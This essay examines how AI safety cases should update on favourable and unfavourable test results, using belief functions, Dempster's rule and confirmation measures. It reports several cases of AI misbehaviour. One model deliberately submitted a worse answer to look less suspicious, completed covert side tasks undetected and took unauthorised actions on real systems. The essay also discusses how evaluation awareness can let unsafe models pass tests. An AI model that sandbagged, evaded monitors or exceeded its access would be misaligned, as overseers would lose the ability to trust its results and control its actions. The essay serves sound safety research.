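Dempster's rule can also produce contraction, where a range narrows whatever the result. In an example that Gong and Meng take from the statistician Andrew Gelman, the world's greatest boxer fights the world's greatest wrestler, and nobody knows anything about their chances. Someone also tosses a fair coin. A witness then reports that either the coin landed heads and the boxer won, or it landed tails and the wrestler won.

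Before the witness's report, half the mass is on "heads, and either fighter wins" and half on "tails, and either fighter wins". The report narrows these to "heads, and the boxer wins" and "tails, and the wrestler wins". The boxer's chance of having won therefore goes from a range of 0 to 1 to exactly 1/2. If the witness had reported that the outcomes didn't match, the chance would also have become 1/2. Under the generalised Bayes rule, the range stays at 0 to 1 in both cases.

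Here the lower value rises and the upper value falls, whereas in a sure gain the whole range moves up. Belief in the boxer's victory goes from 0 to 1/2 after either report, and so does belief in the wrestler's. A developer in the same position could announce that belief in safety had risen without mentioning that belief in the opposite had risen by the same amount.

The simple ticket trade doesn't work here, because someone with a range of 0 to 1 wouldn't have sold the first ticket at an ordinary price, but she is still inconsistent in a milder way. *Fisher's underworld and the behavioral—statistical reliability balance in scientific inference* (Martin, 2023) distinguishes avoiding a sure loss from coherence. Coherence also requires that the most a person says she would pay for a bet is at least what her other bets imply. If she is already committed to paying up to 50 cents for a ticket on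 the boxer after either report, it makes no sense for her to say today that she would pay nothing.

Gong and Meng think that either answer about the boxer could be right, depending on what the witness meant. If he happened to see both events and they matched, his report gives no information about who was likely to win, so the wide range is appropriate. If he meant that the coin somehow decides the fight, the boxer's chance is 1/2. Similarly, a developer who learns that one test verdict was correct has learned much less than one who learns that the test can't be wrong.

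In other cases, whether a range narrows depends only on the choice of rule. In the election poll from the previous section, learning a respondent's party widened the range for Clinton from 30–70% to about 17–83% under the generalised Bayes rule. Dempster's rule gives about 29–71%, still slightly wider than the original, while the geometric rule gives a narrower range of 33–67%. Gong and Meng prove that if either Dempster's rule or the geometric rule widens a range whichever of two possible results occurs, the other must narrow it.

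Dempster's rule is attractive for an assessor who starts with no information, because a test that supports safety with mass 0.6 narrows her range from [0, 1] to [0.6, 1]. The generalised Bayes rule would leave it at [0, 1], as the previous section explained. But Dempster's rule doesn't protect her against sure loss, and none of the three rules both provides this protection and lets her learn from complete ignorance.

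### Recording a bad result

A company can produce much the same pattern by choosing how to record a bad result, without any confusion about an auditor. Suppose one test has already given "safe" a belief of 0.6, with the other 0.4 uncommitted. The table shows what happens when the company adds a second test, again with made-up numbers.

| Second result | How the company records it | Belief in "safe" | Plausibility of "safe" |
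|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.5 for safety | 0.80 | 1 |
| Bad | 0.5 against safety | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| Bad | No information | 0.60 | 1 |
| Bad | 0.2 for safety, because "the test works" | 0.68 | 1 |

In the second row, 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 of the mass falls on contradictory pairs, so the company discards it. Of the remaining 0.7, 0.3 supports safety, which gives a belief of 0.3 / 0.7 ≈ 0.43. If the company instead records every bad result as "no information", its belief in safety can rise but never fall. If it records bad results as in the last row, every result raises that belief.

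The arithmetic is correct in every row, so a reviewer has to challenge the inputs. Treating a bad result as "no information" is hard to defend if a good result counts for safety, because a pass can support safety only if a fail counts against it. If the company says it doesn't know how likely an unsafe assistant is to fail, then it also doesn't know how likely one is to pass, and it has no basis for the 0.5 it gave the good result.

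Dempster's rule is meant for independent evidence, so the company can also inflate belief by counting the same evidence twice. If it enters the first test again as new evidence, belief in safety rises from 0.6 to 0.84.

### Belief functions in safety assurance

Engineers have proposed belief functions for safety cases because an expert may want to distinguish "there is evidence against this claim" from "there is little evidence about it". *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016), a study for NASA, describes several of these methods.

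In a method by Ayoub, Chang, Sokolsky and Lee, reviewers rate both how sufficient and how insufficient each item of evidence is. Making them consider both sides is meant to reduce confirmation bias. The method uses Dempster's rule to combine separate evidence for the same claim. For example, a fault analysis rated 0.7 sufficient and 0.1 insufficient, together with tests rated 0.5 and 0.2, gives a belief of about 0.81. When claims cover different hazards, the method takes a weighted average instead. Ayoub and colleagues acknowledge that evidence in safety arguments often isn't independent.

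Cyra and Górski have reviewers choose phrases. A reviewer rates a claim as acceptable, tolerable, opposable or rejectable, then chooses one of six levels of confidence in that rating. Their method turns the two choices into numbers between 0 and 1, rescales them, and calculates:

- belief = confidence × rating
- plausibility = 1 − confidence × (1 − rating)

A reviewer's choice of phrase can matter as much as the choice of record in the last table. Without the rescaling, "acceptable with very low confidence" gives a belief of 0.2 and a plausibility of 1, so it counts as weak support for the claim and not at all against it. "Opposable with very high confidence" gives a belief of 0.27 and a plausibility of 0.47. So a reviewer who responds to a bad result by lowering her confidence, but keeps the rating at "acceptable", never records evidence against safety.

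Guiochet, Hoang and Kaâniche go further and leave disbelief out of their model, according to Graydon and Holloway. A reviewer can still give a claim less support after a bad result, but she can't record the result as evidence that the claim is false.

Later work from the same research group tries to put the calculations on a firmer basis. In *Confidence assessment in safety argument structure*, Idmessaoud, Dubois and Guiochet (2023) write the relations between evidence and claims as logical expressions, then derive a formula for how uncertainty passes from evidence to claims. They also offer a version without numbers. *A qualitative counterpart of belief functions with application to uncertainty propagation* gives one reason to want such a version, describing the usual numerical inputs as "often a naive encoding of qualitative expert inputs".

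Graydon and Holloway wanted to know whether such methods could support a decision to put a critical system into service. They examined twelve proposals, six of which used belief functions or closely related methods. For each proposal, they looked for evidence that it worked, tried to reproduce its published example, and altered the example to see whether the method would give an implausible answer. They kept the original weights and formulas where they could, so that nobody could blame a bad answer on misuse.

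The researchers found implausible answers for nine of the twelve methods. Two of the others, including Guiochet's, had no worked example they could reproduce, and the third had no example suitable for altering. The study found no counterexample to Guiochet's method because it didn't test that method.

One counterexample extends Ayoub's method to a system with 21 hazards. Belief in overall safety starts at 0.801. Operating history then shows that one hazard is occurring far more often than the safety case allows. Belief that this hazard is under control falls from 0.815 to 0.326, but belief in overall safety falls only to 0.777 because the method averages over all the hazards. If new tests had also raised belief about the other 20 hazards from 0.80 to 0.85 (a change not in the original example), overall belief would have risen to 0.825. A developer could then report more confidence in a system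 with a known, uncontrolled hazard.

In another variant, the evidence about one hazard turns out to be worthless, and overall belief falls only to 0.765. Graydon and Holloway then relabel 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or the evidence, and report that belief drops to 0.079. That figure seems to be an arithmetic error. For three equally weighted hazards, the formula they quote gives about 0.56, and dividing the total by 21 instead of 3 gives 0.079. The corrected fall is still much too large for a change of labels. However, they say the relabelled argument becomes unacceptable because its uncertainty is so high, but the corrected uncertainty is only about 0.07.

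Cyra and Górski's method has almost the reverse problem when a claim requires every hazard to be controlled. It multiplies the beliefs, so small doubts about each of 20 hazards leave very low confidence in the whole system. In one example, reviewers have at least high confidence about every hazard, but the safety claim gets the same rating as when one hazard has almost no supporting evidence.

The methods also lacked evidence that they worked in practice. Cyra and Górski compared their method's results with the judgments of 31 master's students and found that they differed by roughly one step on the rating scale. But they used the same data to adjust and test the method. The only other empirical evidence was a survey in which 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that a different method would make assessments more accurate. Graydon and Holloway concluded that nobody had shown any of the methods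 to be trustworthy enough for decisions about critical systems.

Graydon and Holloway's conclusion isn't specific to belief functions. In one method that uses ordinary probabilities, confidence in safety fell only from 90% to 86% when confidence that engineers had found all the hazards dropped from 99.9% to 0.1%. Graydon and Holloway don't say that the underlying mathematics is wrong.

No safety case published in 2025 or 2026 for a frontier AI model appears to use belief functions. Barrett and colleagues express confidence in their cyberattack case as a probability. The closest work seems to be *Uncertainty in Assurance Case Pattern for Machine Learning* (2024), which draws on recent research into expert uncertainty to help product owners choose between approaches to robust machine learning early in development.

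### Is belief a betting price?

Shafer and Philippe Smets, another leading defender of belief functions, would object to the ticket trade. For them, belief measures how strongly the evidence supports a claim, which needn't be the price at which someone would bet on it. The averaging rule for probabilities then doesn't automatically apply to belief, so a rise after every result isn't necessarily a mistake. Gong and Meng partly agree. They consider a sure gain unacceptable if the numbers are betting prices, but say it may be harmless if the ranges are only estimates, like confidence intervals.

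This is a good reply to someone who assumes that every number between 0 and 1 is a probability. But a company that releases a model once belief passes some threshold uses belief much like a betting price. If the company treats the 1/2 from the audit as a probability and faces the payoffs from the broken-alarm example, it will release the model after either report and again lose 0.2 on average.

Smets accepted that people need probabilities when they act, so he proposed reasoning with belief functions and converting them to probabilities when a decision is due. The conversion splits the mass on each set equally among its members. In the first example in this section, "safe" would get 0.5 plus a third of the uncommitted 0.3, or 0.6. The conversion changes nothing in the audit, because the evaluator's mass is already divided equally among "safe", "flaw 1" and "flaw 2" before the report, and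 between "safe" and one flaw afterwards. The probability of safety still goes from 1/3 to 1/2.

A defender could appeal to another distinction Smets discussed, between *revision* and *focusing*. In revision, someone learns a fact that changes her general picture of the world, such as that the coin decides the fight. In focusing, she applies the picture she already has to one case. If "the auditor clears flaw 1" is a revision, it isn't one of two possible reports, so there is nothing to average over. But a company can list an evaluation's possible results in advance. The evaluator knew that the auditor would clear one flaw or the other, so the defence doesn't fit this case.

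Shafer pointed towards a remedy in 1985, when he argued that conditioning needs a *protocol*, which specifies what someone might learn as well as what she did learn. In *Comment* (2021), his reply to Gong and Meng, Shafer accepts that updating becomes problematic once probabilities are imprecise. For the audit, the protocol has to include how the auditor chooses a report when the model is safe. If she is equally likely to choose either report, the evaluator splits the mass of 1/3 on "safe" into 1/6 for each. Dempster's rule then gives (1/6) / (1/6 + 1/3) = 1/3, the same answer as Bayes' rule.

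Dempster's rule can avoid sure loss in other settings too, given enough structure. Martin uses it to combine background information with data and claims that the result meets a standard of statistical reliability that also rules out sure loss. That standard limits how often a method gives strong support to false claims, so a company would need to know how its tests behave before it could rely on the result.

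Dempster's rule can still raise confidence after every report when the evaluator knows only part of the reporting rule. Suppose she learns that an auditor of a safe model clears flaw 1 between 40% and 60% of the time. She can then divide most of the mass on "safe" between the two possible reports, but Dempster's rule still raises the probability of safety from 1/3 to 0.375 after either one. The generalised Bayes rule gives a range of about 0.286 to 0.375, which includes the original 1/3. The evaluator should report that range until she finds out how the auditor chooses.

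## How do published AI safety arguments treat unfavourable results?

A company can make every result raise belief in safety if it chooses how to record the bad ones. Readers can check whether AI developers do anything like this in a published safety argument by looking at which results the developers said would lower their confidence, and whether any did.

Weak evidence is easily confused with evidence that an author would have counted as favourable either way. Evidence is weak if a dangerous model would probably have produced much the same results as a safe one, and a better test can fix this. Counting both a result and its opposite in favour of the same claim is a mistake in reasoning, which a better test would not correct. Developers usually publish only the result they got, so a critic who accuses them of this mistake needs to cite a passage in which they treat both results as favourable.

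### Google DeepMind's argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro

In its 2025 safety case, Google DeepMind assumes that a misaligned AI could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of a highly skilled human and at least basic situational awareness, meaning some understanding of what it is and where it is running. The company argues that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the company's technical report, the model solved 2 of 5 stealth challenges and 2 of 11 situational awareness challenges.

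Google DeepMind regularly tests its models to find out whether they need stronger safeguards, and it sets alert thresholds below the levels of ability it considers critical. It therefore treats higher scores as unfavourable, unlike lower ones.

The safety case requires Gemini to lack only one of the two abilities, stealth or situational awareness, so it could still hold after a high stealth score if Gemini's situational awareness were poor. Confidence should fall anyway, as it did in the earlier example of a company that turned to its safeguards.

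*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes how an outside team of six examined the argument. Each member spent about a day a week on the review for three months. They had little contact with Google DeepMind, which clarified its main claim at the start and was able to comment on a draft. The reviewers first read the safety case separately and listed their concerns. Together, they then worked out how Gemini might cause harm, looked for evidence against the premises, and wrote three counter-cases arguing that the safety case did not justify deployment.

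The reviewers asked whether the test tasks represented the abilities in question, whether Gemini reliably did badly on them, and how much this showed about Gemini in deployment. They graded the evidence on a five-point scale from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. They judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini doesn't reliably show top human-level stealth on those tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacks such stealth in deployment. They reached the same verdict on situational awareness.

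They had several reasons for this gap. The situational awareness tests were narrow, and the stealth tests were less independent than their number suggested. Google DeepMind also hadn't ruled out sandbagging or specified whether "the model" included the tools and memory it might have in deployment. These problems make a low score less informative, but they don't show that Google DeepMind would have welcomed a high one.

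The reviewers also challenged the premise that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused estimated losses of at least 2 billion dollars in the UK alone. Their other main example was a bad software deployment that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than 460 million dollars in 2012, which is below their own 1 billion dollar threshold for severe financial harm. Both were accidents, so they don't show what a scheming model could do. But the CrowdStrike outage is evidence against Google DeepMind's supporting claim that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, and if that claim is false, low stealth scores are less reassuring.

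The team set out to show that Gemini wasn't safe to deploy, as a check on the developer's bias towards its own case. They still gave the tests credit for supporting the narrow claims, though reviewers with this aim could make the opposite mistake and treat every result as grounds for doubt. They acknowledged that they couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had written it as research. If it was research, some of their demands may be too strict. Their request for a statement of what behaviour would invalidate the case seems reasonable either way, because without one a reader can't tell how high the scores would have to be before Google DeepMind withdrew its claim.

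### What follows from a clean audit?

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) covers the risk that Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company had released to a small group of customers, will take harmful actions that nobody asked for. The company found no sign of hidden, coherent goals. It concludes that either the model has no unknown dangerous tendencies, or it has some and hid them, or it has some that the tests didn't bring out often or clearly enough for anyone to notice.

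System cards are the documents in which developers describe a new model and its test results. A common worry is that a deceptive model's system card would look the same as an honest model's. If a model could reliably hide its aims, a clean audit would be no evidence against deception. Anthropic therefore needs to show that Mythos Preview is bad at hiding its aims. The company tested whether the model could reason without revealing its thoughts, keep a secret, and carry out a forbidden side task without being caught.

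In one unfavourable result, Mythos Preview occasionally completed a side task undetected even while writing out long chains of reasoning, which no earlier Claude model had done. Its success rate was still low, so Anthropic remained moderately confident that the model couldn't reliably hide complex plans. But the company said its overall confidence was lower than for previous models, partly because covert abilities had improved.

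When Anthropic discusses sandbagging, it comes closer to reaching the same conclusion whatever the result, because it uses much the same premise to dismiss sandbagging whether or not a score fits the trend. Mythos Preview improved on earlier models by a plausible amount on the side tasks. Anthropic counts this as evidence against sandbagging because it doubts that the model could have adjusted its performance to fit the trend. Mythos Preview did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.6, on two other tests of covert ability. Anthropic calls this surprising but still thinks sandbagging is unlikely, because the model probably couldn't devise and carry out such a well-calibrated strategy unnoticed.

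If a score that fits the trend is evidence against sandbagging, one that breaks it must be evidence for sandbagging. Anthropic accepts this in practice. It lists the lack of a reliable improvement over Opus 4.6 among its reasons for limited confidence. It also discloses a transcript in which the model deliberately submitted a worse answer than it could have, to look less suspicious. Anthropic relies heavily on its view of what the model can't do, but it doesn't count both kinds of score as favourable.

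Anthropic also argues that earlier Claude models have been in use for some time without showing signs of coherent hidden goals, and that it developed Mythos Preview in a broadly similar way. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* calls this argument weak and notes that Anthropic admits this. Anthropic gives it less weight than before because the jump in ability from Opus 4.6 was unusually large. Still, evidence of hidden goals in an earlier model would have counted against Mythos Preview.

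### Bad behaviour that changed the assessment

Anthropic names several findings that could have raised its estimate of the risk, including hidden goals, deceptive reasoning and a willingness to undermine safeguards. It did find that Mythos Preview occasionally ignored instructions or took reckless measures to finish its task when it met an obstacle. By Anthropic's automated count, the model was dishonest about such actions, or tried to make them harder to notice, in fewer than 0.0002% of its outputs.

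An unfavourable result lowered Anthropic's confidence at one step of its argument. Anthropic considers six routes to harm, and the result affected the one in which a model sets up an unmonitored copy of itself on the company's systems. Anthropic regards the model's apparent lack of inclination to try these routes as moderately strong reassurance for the other five but weak reassurance for this one, partly because the model might set up a copy simply to get round a technical limit.

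It is less clear how published safety arguments treat a failed audit. Anthropic has tested its audits on deliberately misaligned models four times. The audits detected the problem in the first three exercises but missed it in the fourth, in which researchers had trained a model to introduce flaws into code under certain conditions.

Anthropic considers this miss consistent with its general claim that audits may overlook behaviour that is rare or absent under test conditions. It is, but a successful audit would also have been consistent with the claim, which is only that audits *may* overlook such behaviour. The safety argument also depends on a clean audit being good evidence of alignment, and the miss must count against that assumption.

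A hypothetical calculation gives a rough sense of how much the miss weakens a clean audit as evidence of alignment. Suppose an assessor starts by assuming that every detection rate is equally likely and that the four exercises are equally difficult. After three successes, she expects an audit to catch 80% of misaligned models, and after the miss, 67%. If aligned models always pass, the likelihood ratio for a clean audit falls from 5 to 3. The real fall may be smaller, because the researchers chose a behaviour that would be hard to detect.

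Anthropic adds that its monitoring of ordinary use detects the planted behaviour and its training monitors detect the data used to produce it. These results support confidence in the monitoring but don't restore confidence in the audit. Under the stricter bumpers proposal described earlier, a miss of this kind would be a sign that the audits are inadequate.

Anthropic's update also has a section headed "Observations that could change our risk assessment", but it names no specific observations. It says only that many findings could make parts of the assessment inapplicable to a later model, and that Anthropic would probably repeat the analysis for training runs that might change the conclusion. Anthropic explains what would have counted against Mythos Preview, but not what would lead it to withdraw its rating.

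### When the rating changed

Anthropic began the series in October 2025 with a trial version, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). The report appeared alongside a review by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's rating of the risk from misaligned actions has since changed as follows.

| Date | Models | Risk rating |
|---|---|---|
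| October 2025 | Models in use in summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 | Very low |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and the internal "Model 2" | Low |

Such a coarse scale can hide an increase in risk. In April, Anthropic described Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model so far, but thought it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. It compared the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients to more dangerous places. Anthropic thought the risk had risen but still labelled it "very low". In June, Anthropic (2026) called the risk "low" in the summary of its system card, then corrected this to "very low" to match the main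 text.

The rating rose in August, and Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic had turned off the models' cyber safeguards for testing, and a misconfigured test environment let the models reach the internet. In a fourth incident, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions.

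These incidents lowered a developer's stated confidence in safety, as unfavourable results should. However, The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes Anthropic as saying that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'". The Next Web concludes that Anthropic raised the rating because of uncertainty, not new evidence. That contrast is doubtful because the incidents are new evidence and seem to have made Anthropic less certain. But if they changed the rating and not the written argument's conclusion, the argument probably gives such incidents too little weight.

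The forum post *making sense of the misalignment risk model*, which goes through the August report claim by claim, suggests that the incidents had some effect on the argument. Anthropic claims that severe misalignment across many situations is unlikely unless someone trains a model to have it, but it was less confident of this after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic also acknowledged that it hadn't yet reviewed the transcripts of the incident at the UK AI Security Institute. A company can reasonably raise its estimate of risk before it has reviewed all the evidence, provided that the remaining evidence could lower the estimate as well as raise it.

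According to the post, the most important claim in the August report is that models are unlikely to be good at secretly undermining oversight. Anthropic relies on this claim when it treats the absence of warning signs as evidence that there is no problem. The averaging rule supports this inference, but if a dangerous model could easily avoid showing warning signs, their absence lowers the estimated risk only slightly. The post notes that sandbagging is an awkward case because it is inherently hard to detect.

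### Tests that no longer settle the matter

In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of automating AI research because it couldn't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that the model had reached the top of most of the relevant tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

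The survey could have gone against the company, because staff could have answered that Opus 4.6 was ready to replace a junior colleague, but it is still thin evidence. The high test scores also count against a claim that the model lacks an ability, and a company that moves from tests to a survey still has to count them. In August, Axios quoted Anthropic as "less confident" in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in ability. Reporting lower confidence is a better response than treating the survey as a full replacement for the tests.

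In other cases, outsiders can't check whether a result would be unfavourable. Anthropic said its normal safeguards would have prevented the behaviour in the three incidents it reported, which moves the argument from the models' conduct to the safeguards. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, replied in a follow-up letter that nobody outside Anthropic could evaluate this assurance without the logs. The office also complained that Anthropic had mentioned follow-up experiments but given very little information about their results.

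Uncertainty can also delay a release. In August, Axios reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because the company couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI acted without proof of danger, which fits a safety case's starting presumption that a system is unsafe.

### Can any result count against the case for catastrophe?

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who founded the AI company Mechanize, bring the opposite charge against people who expect AI to destroy humanity. Their *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticises Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book argues that AIs trained by methods like today's will acquire alien preferences and, once they are more powerful than humans, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. Yudkowsky popularised the name "conservation of expected evidence" in an essay,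 so it seems fair to judge his argument by that principle.

Barnett and colleagues ask for testable predictions about existing systems, not for a hostile superintelligence as proof, and say that without such predictions the theory is "functionally unfalsifiable". Millions of people use AI every day, often in situations that never appeared in its training data, and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI's friendly talk is "just not very much evidence" about its real preferences, because developers trained it until it talked that way. Barnett and colleagues compare this reasoning to suspecting that a colleague who brings in homemade cookies is planning to poison everyone.

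Yudkowsky and Soares treat bad behaviour as evidence for their theory. They list cases in which models blackmailed people in tests, cheated on coding tasks and flattered users, and say this is just what the theory predicts. If bad behaviour supports the theory, good behaviour must count against it, but perhaps not by much. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model with alien preferences behaves badly in 5% of tests and a model without them does so in 1%. One bad result then multiplies the odds that a model has alien preferences by 5, while one good result multiplies them by about 0.96.

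But small effects add up. A hundred independent good results would divide the odds by about 62. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that the results aren't independent. If training makes a model friendly in everyday conversation whatever its preferences, a million friendly conversations may show little more than one does. Barnett and colleagues would answer that people now use these models in a huge variety of new situations. The two sides disagree about how strong the evidence is, and in the passages Barnett and colleagues quote, Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim that friendly behaviour supports their theory.

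The same question applies to the critics. Barnett and colleagues treat friendly behaviour as evidence against alien preferences, but they also think the listed misbehaviour fits their own view better, because all of it is distinctly human. Adversarial prompts can make current models act in ways that look alien, but the critics think this shows little, since they see no reason to expect people to choose a superintelligent AI's inputs that way. Alien behaviour in ordinary use would still count against their view. That view would be easier to test if they said beforehand what behaviour they would classify as alien.

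A commenter on the forum where the essay also appeared says Yudkowsky deserves no credit for predicting the failures of modern AI systems, because researchers had seen programs exploit badly designed rewards long before he wrote about it. In a bicycle simulation from 1998, a program received rewards for riding towards a goal but no penalty for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles. If ordinary experience already leads people to expect models to exploit their rewards, further examples are weak evidence that models have alien preferences.

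Other commenters defended the book's approach. One argued that dangerous behaviour may not appear until AIs are much more capable, and that if a person can already think of a deceptive strategy that current models can't carry out, it is reasonable to worry that later models will. The commenter added that critics dismiss such behaviour as artificial when researchers produce it in an experiment.

This reply also rules out using current models' bad behaviour as support, because a theory that makes no predictions about those models can't be strengthened or weakened by how they behave. Defenders could say that current models are weak evidence in both directions, and that the case for catastrophe rests mainly on its reasoning. The main issue would then be whether that reasoning is good, and the list of misbehaving models would matter less than suggested.

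Another commenter thought the dispute over alien preferences was a distraction, because a superintelligent AI could be disastrous if its preferences merely differed from what humans collectively want. That claim is easier to support, since human-like misbehaviour would be evidence for it. But as someone else objected, Yudkowsky and Soares make a different argument, so evidence for this claim doesn't establish theirs.

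Two participants tried to settle part of their disagreement with a bet. People who expect catastrophe have little reason to accept an ordinary bet, because the winnings would be useless to them if they were right. The pessimist therefore suggested taking 1,000 dollars now and repaying 2,000 dollars, adjusted for investment returns, in 2035. The sceptic liked the idea, but they hadn't agreed on final terms. The pessimist would lose money if the world were still running normally in 2035.

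## How strongly does one evaluation result count?

Anthropic and its critics disagree about how much a clean audit proves, and the two sides in the argument over friendly chatbots disagree about much the same thing. In both disputes, how strongly a result counts depends on how probable it is if the claim is true and how probable it is if the claim is false. The label "pass" or "fail" doesn't settle how strong the evidence is, or even whether it supports the claim or counts against it.

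I. J. Good illustrated this with ravens, in an example that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend to people who assess safety evidence. Suppose you want to know whether all ravens are black, and you live in one of two worlds. The first has 100 black ravens and a million other birds. The second has 1,000 black ravens, one white raven and a million other birds. Someone picks a bird at random, and it is a black raven. Picking a black raven is about ten times as probable in the second world as in the first, so the black raven is evidence that not all ravens are black.

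### Confirmation measures

Bloomfield and Rushby's approach to safety cases, *Assurance 2.0*, requires evidence to discriminate between a claim and its denial. To judge how well it does so, they use *confirmation measures*. Here are two, for a claim C and evidence E:

**Keynes's measure = log [P(C given E) / P(C)]**

**Good's measure = log [P(E given C) / P(E given not C)]**

Good's measure is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, and he and Alan Turing used it to break codes in the Second World War. The logarithm makes both measures positive for supporting evidence, negative for opposing evidence and zero for irrelevant evidence. The table applies both measures, with base-10 logarithms, to the earlier made-up test, which a safe assistant passes with probability 0.95 and an unsafe one with probability 0.40. It also includes simple subtraction for comparison.

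| Result | Confidence, starting from 0.90 | Subtraction | Keynes | Good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 0.955 | 0.055 | 0.03 | 0.38 |
| Fail | 0.429 | −0.471 | −0.32 | −1.08 |

The measures can rank two results differently. If one result raises an assessor's confidence from 0.50 to 0.90 and another raises it from 0.90 to 0.99, Keynes's measure gives 0.26 and 0.04, but Good's gives 0.95 and 1.04. Bloomfield and Rushby expect the measures to agree when evidence is strong, so this doesn't trouble them. They also see some value in using several measures, since each requires the assessor to answer a different question. For Good's measure, she has to estimate how probable the evidence would be if the claim were false, which a developer who believes in its product may not have considered.

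None of these measures lets a pass and a fail both support safety. According to *Comments and Criticism* (2000), evidence confirms a hypothesis on measures of this kind exactly when it raises the hypothesis's probability, and the averaging rule prevents a pass and a fail from both doing that. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap's measure, P(C and E) − P(C) × P(E), shows this directly. In the example, it gives 0.0495 for a pass and −0.0495 for a fail, and the two values always sum to zero.

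Evidence can score high on a confirmation measure and still leave the claim improbable. If a claim has a prior probability of one in a million, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 raises it only to about one in a thousand. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) therefore uses the measures to decide whether evidence discriminates well enough, then takes the posterior probability as the confidence in the claim.

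### A test that some models recognise

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make a pass weaker evidence of safety and, in extreme cases, evidence against it. Suppose an unsafe model almost always behaves well when it recognises the test.

| Type of model | Before the test | Chance of a pass | After a pass | After a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.944 | 0.480 |
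| Unsafe and unaware | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.013 | 0.512 |
| Unsafe and aware | 0.04 | 0.98 | 0.043 | 0.009 |

The overall chance of a pass is 0.855 + 0.012 + 0.0392 = 0.9062, so the probability of safety after a pass is 0.855 / 0.9062 ≈ 0.944. The pass raises confidence in safety, but nearly all of the improvement comes from ruling out unsafe models that are unaware. The probability that the model is unsafe and aware rises slightly, and now makes up about three quarters of the remaining risk. Running the same test again would do little to reduce the risk from aware models.

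Now suppose every unsafe model is aware, as the sceptical reviewer suspected earlier. An unsafe model then passes with probability 0.98, compared with 0.95 for a safe one. A pass lowers the probability of safety from 0.90 to 0.897, and a fail raises it to 0.957. A developer who believed this could coherently treat a fail as reassuring, because an unsafe model would be less likely to fail than a safe one. But the developer would also have to report every pass as slight evidence that the model is unsafe.

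With these pass rates, a pass counts against safety only if more than 96% of unsafe models recognise the test. The reversal also depends on treating all fails alike. A safe model might fail 5% of the time because it makes careless errors that the scoring program flags. But if the test catches a model hiding a deliberate flaw, and safe models never do that, the model is unsafe regardless of how many others would have recognised the test.

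*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that honeypots, which are staged opportunities for a model to do harm apparently unnoticed, can reveal misalignment but can never provide robust evidence of alignment. This is coherent if "robust" means "strong", though it may sound as if it breaks the rule. If a misaligned model did harm in a honeypot 2% of the time and an aligned one never did, doing harm would prove misalignment, while not doing harm would raise a 0.90 probability of alignment only to 0.902. If misaligned models did harm 90% of the time, not doing harm would raise the probability to 0.989. The claim that honeypots can never provide robust evidence of alignment therefore needs the further premise that dangerous models would usually recognize them.

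### What if the model mentions the test?

Models sometimes write that a task looks like a test. A developer can't count both this remark and its absence as evidence of safety, though they might take the remark as a sign of openness and silence as a sign that the model didn't notice.

Suppose that, in the first version of the example, safe models mention the test in 30% of their passes and unsafe models that are unaware of the test never do. How much a mention should raise or lower confidence that a model is safe then depends on how often unsafe models that are aware of the test mention it.

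| How often unsafe, aware models mention the test when they pass | Safe, after a pass with a remark | Safe, after a pass without one |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.916 | 0.956 |
| 5% | 0.992 | 0.924 |

A pass alone gives 0.944. If unsafe models tend to reveal their suspicions, a remark makes the pass less reassuring, and silence makes it more reassuring. If they tend to keep quiet, it is the other way round. The developer has to decide which it expects before it reads the transcripts. (All four figures are above 0.90, but that isn't a violation of the averaging rule, because a fail is still possible and would lower confidence to 0.480.)

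### How often do models recognise tests?

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well 12 models can distinguish tests from real use. They collected 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from evaluations and 333 from ordinary use. They showed each record to a model and asked it up to five questions about where the record came from, choosing the questions that worked best for that model. The record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

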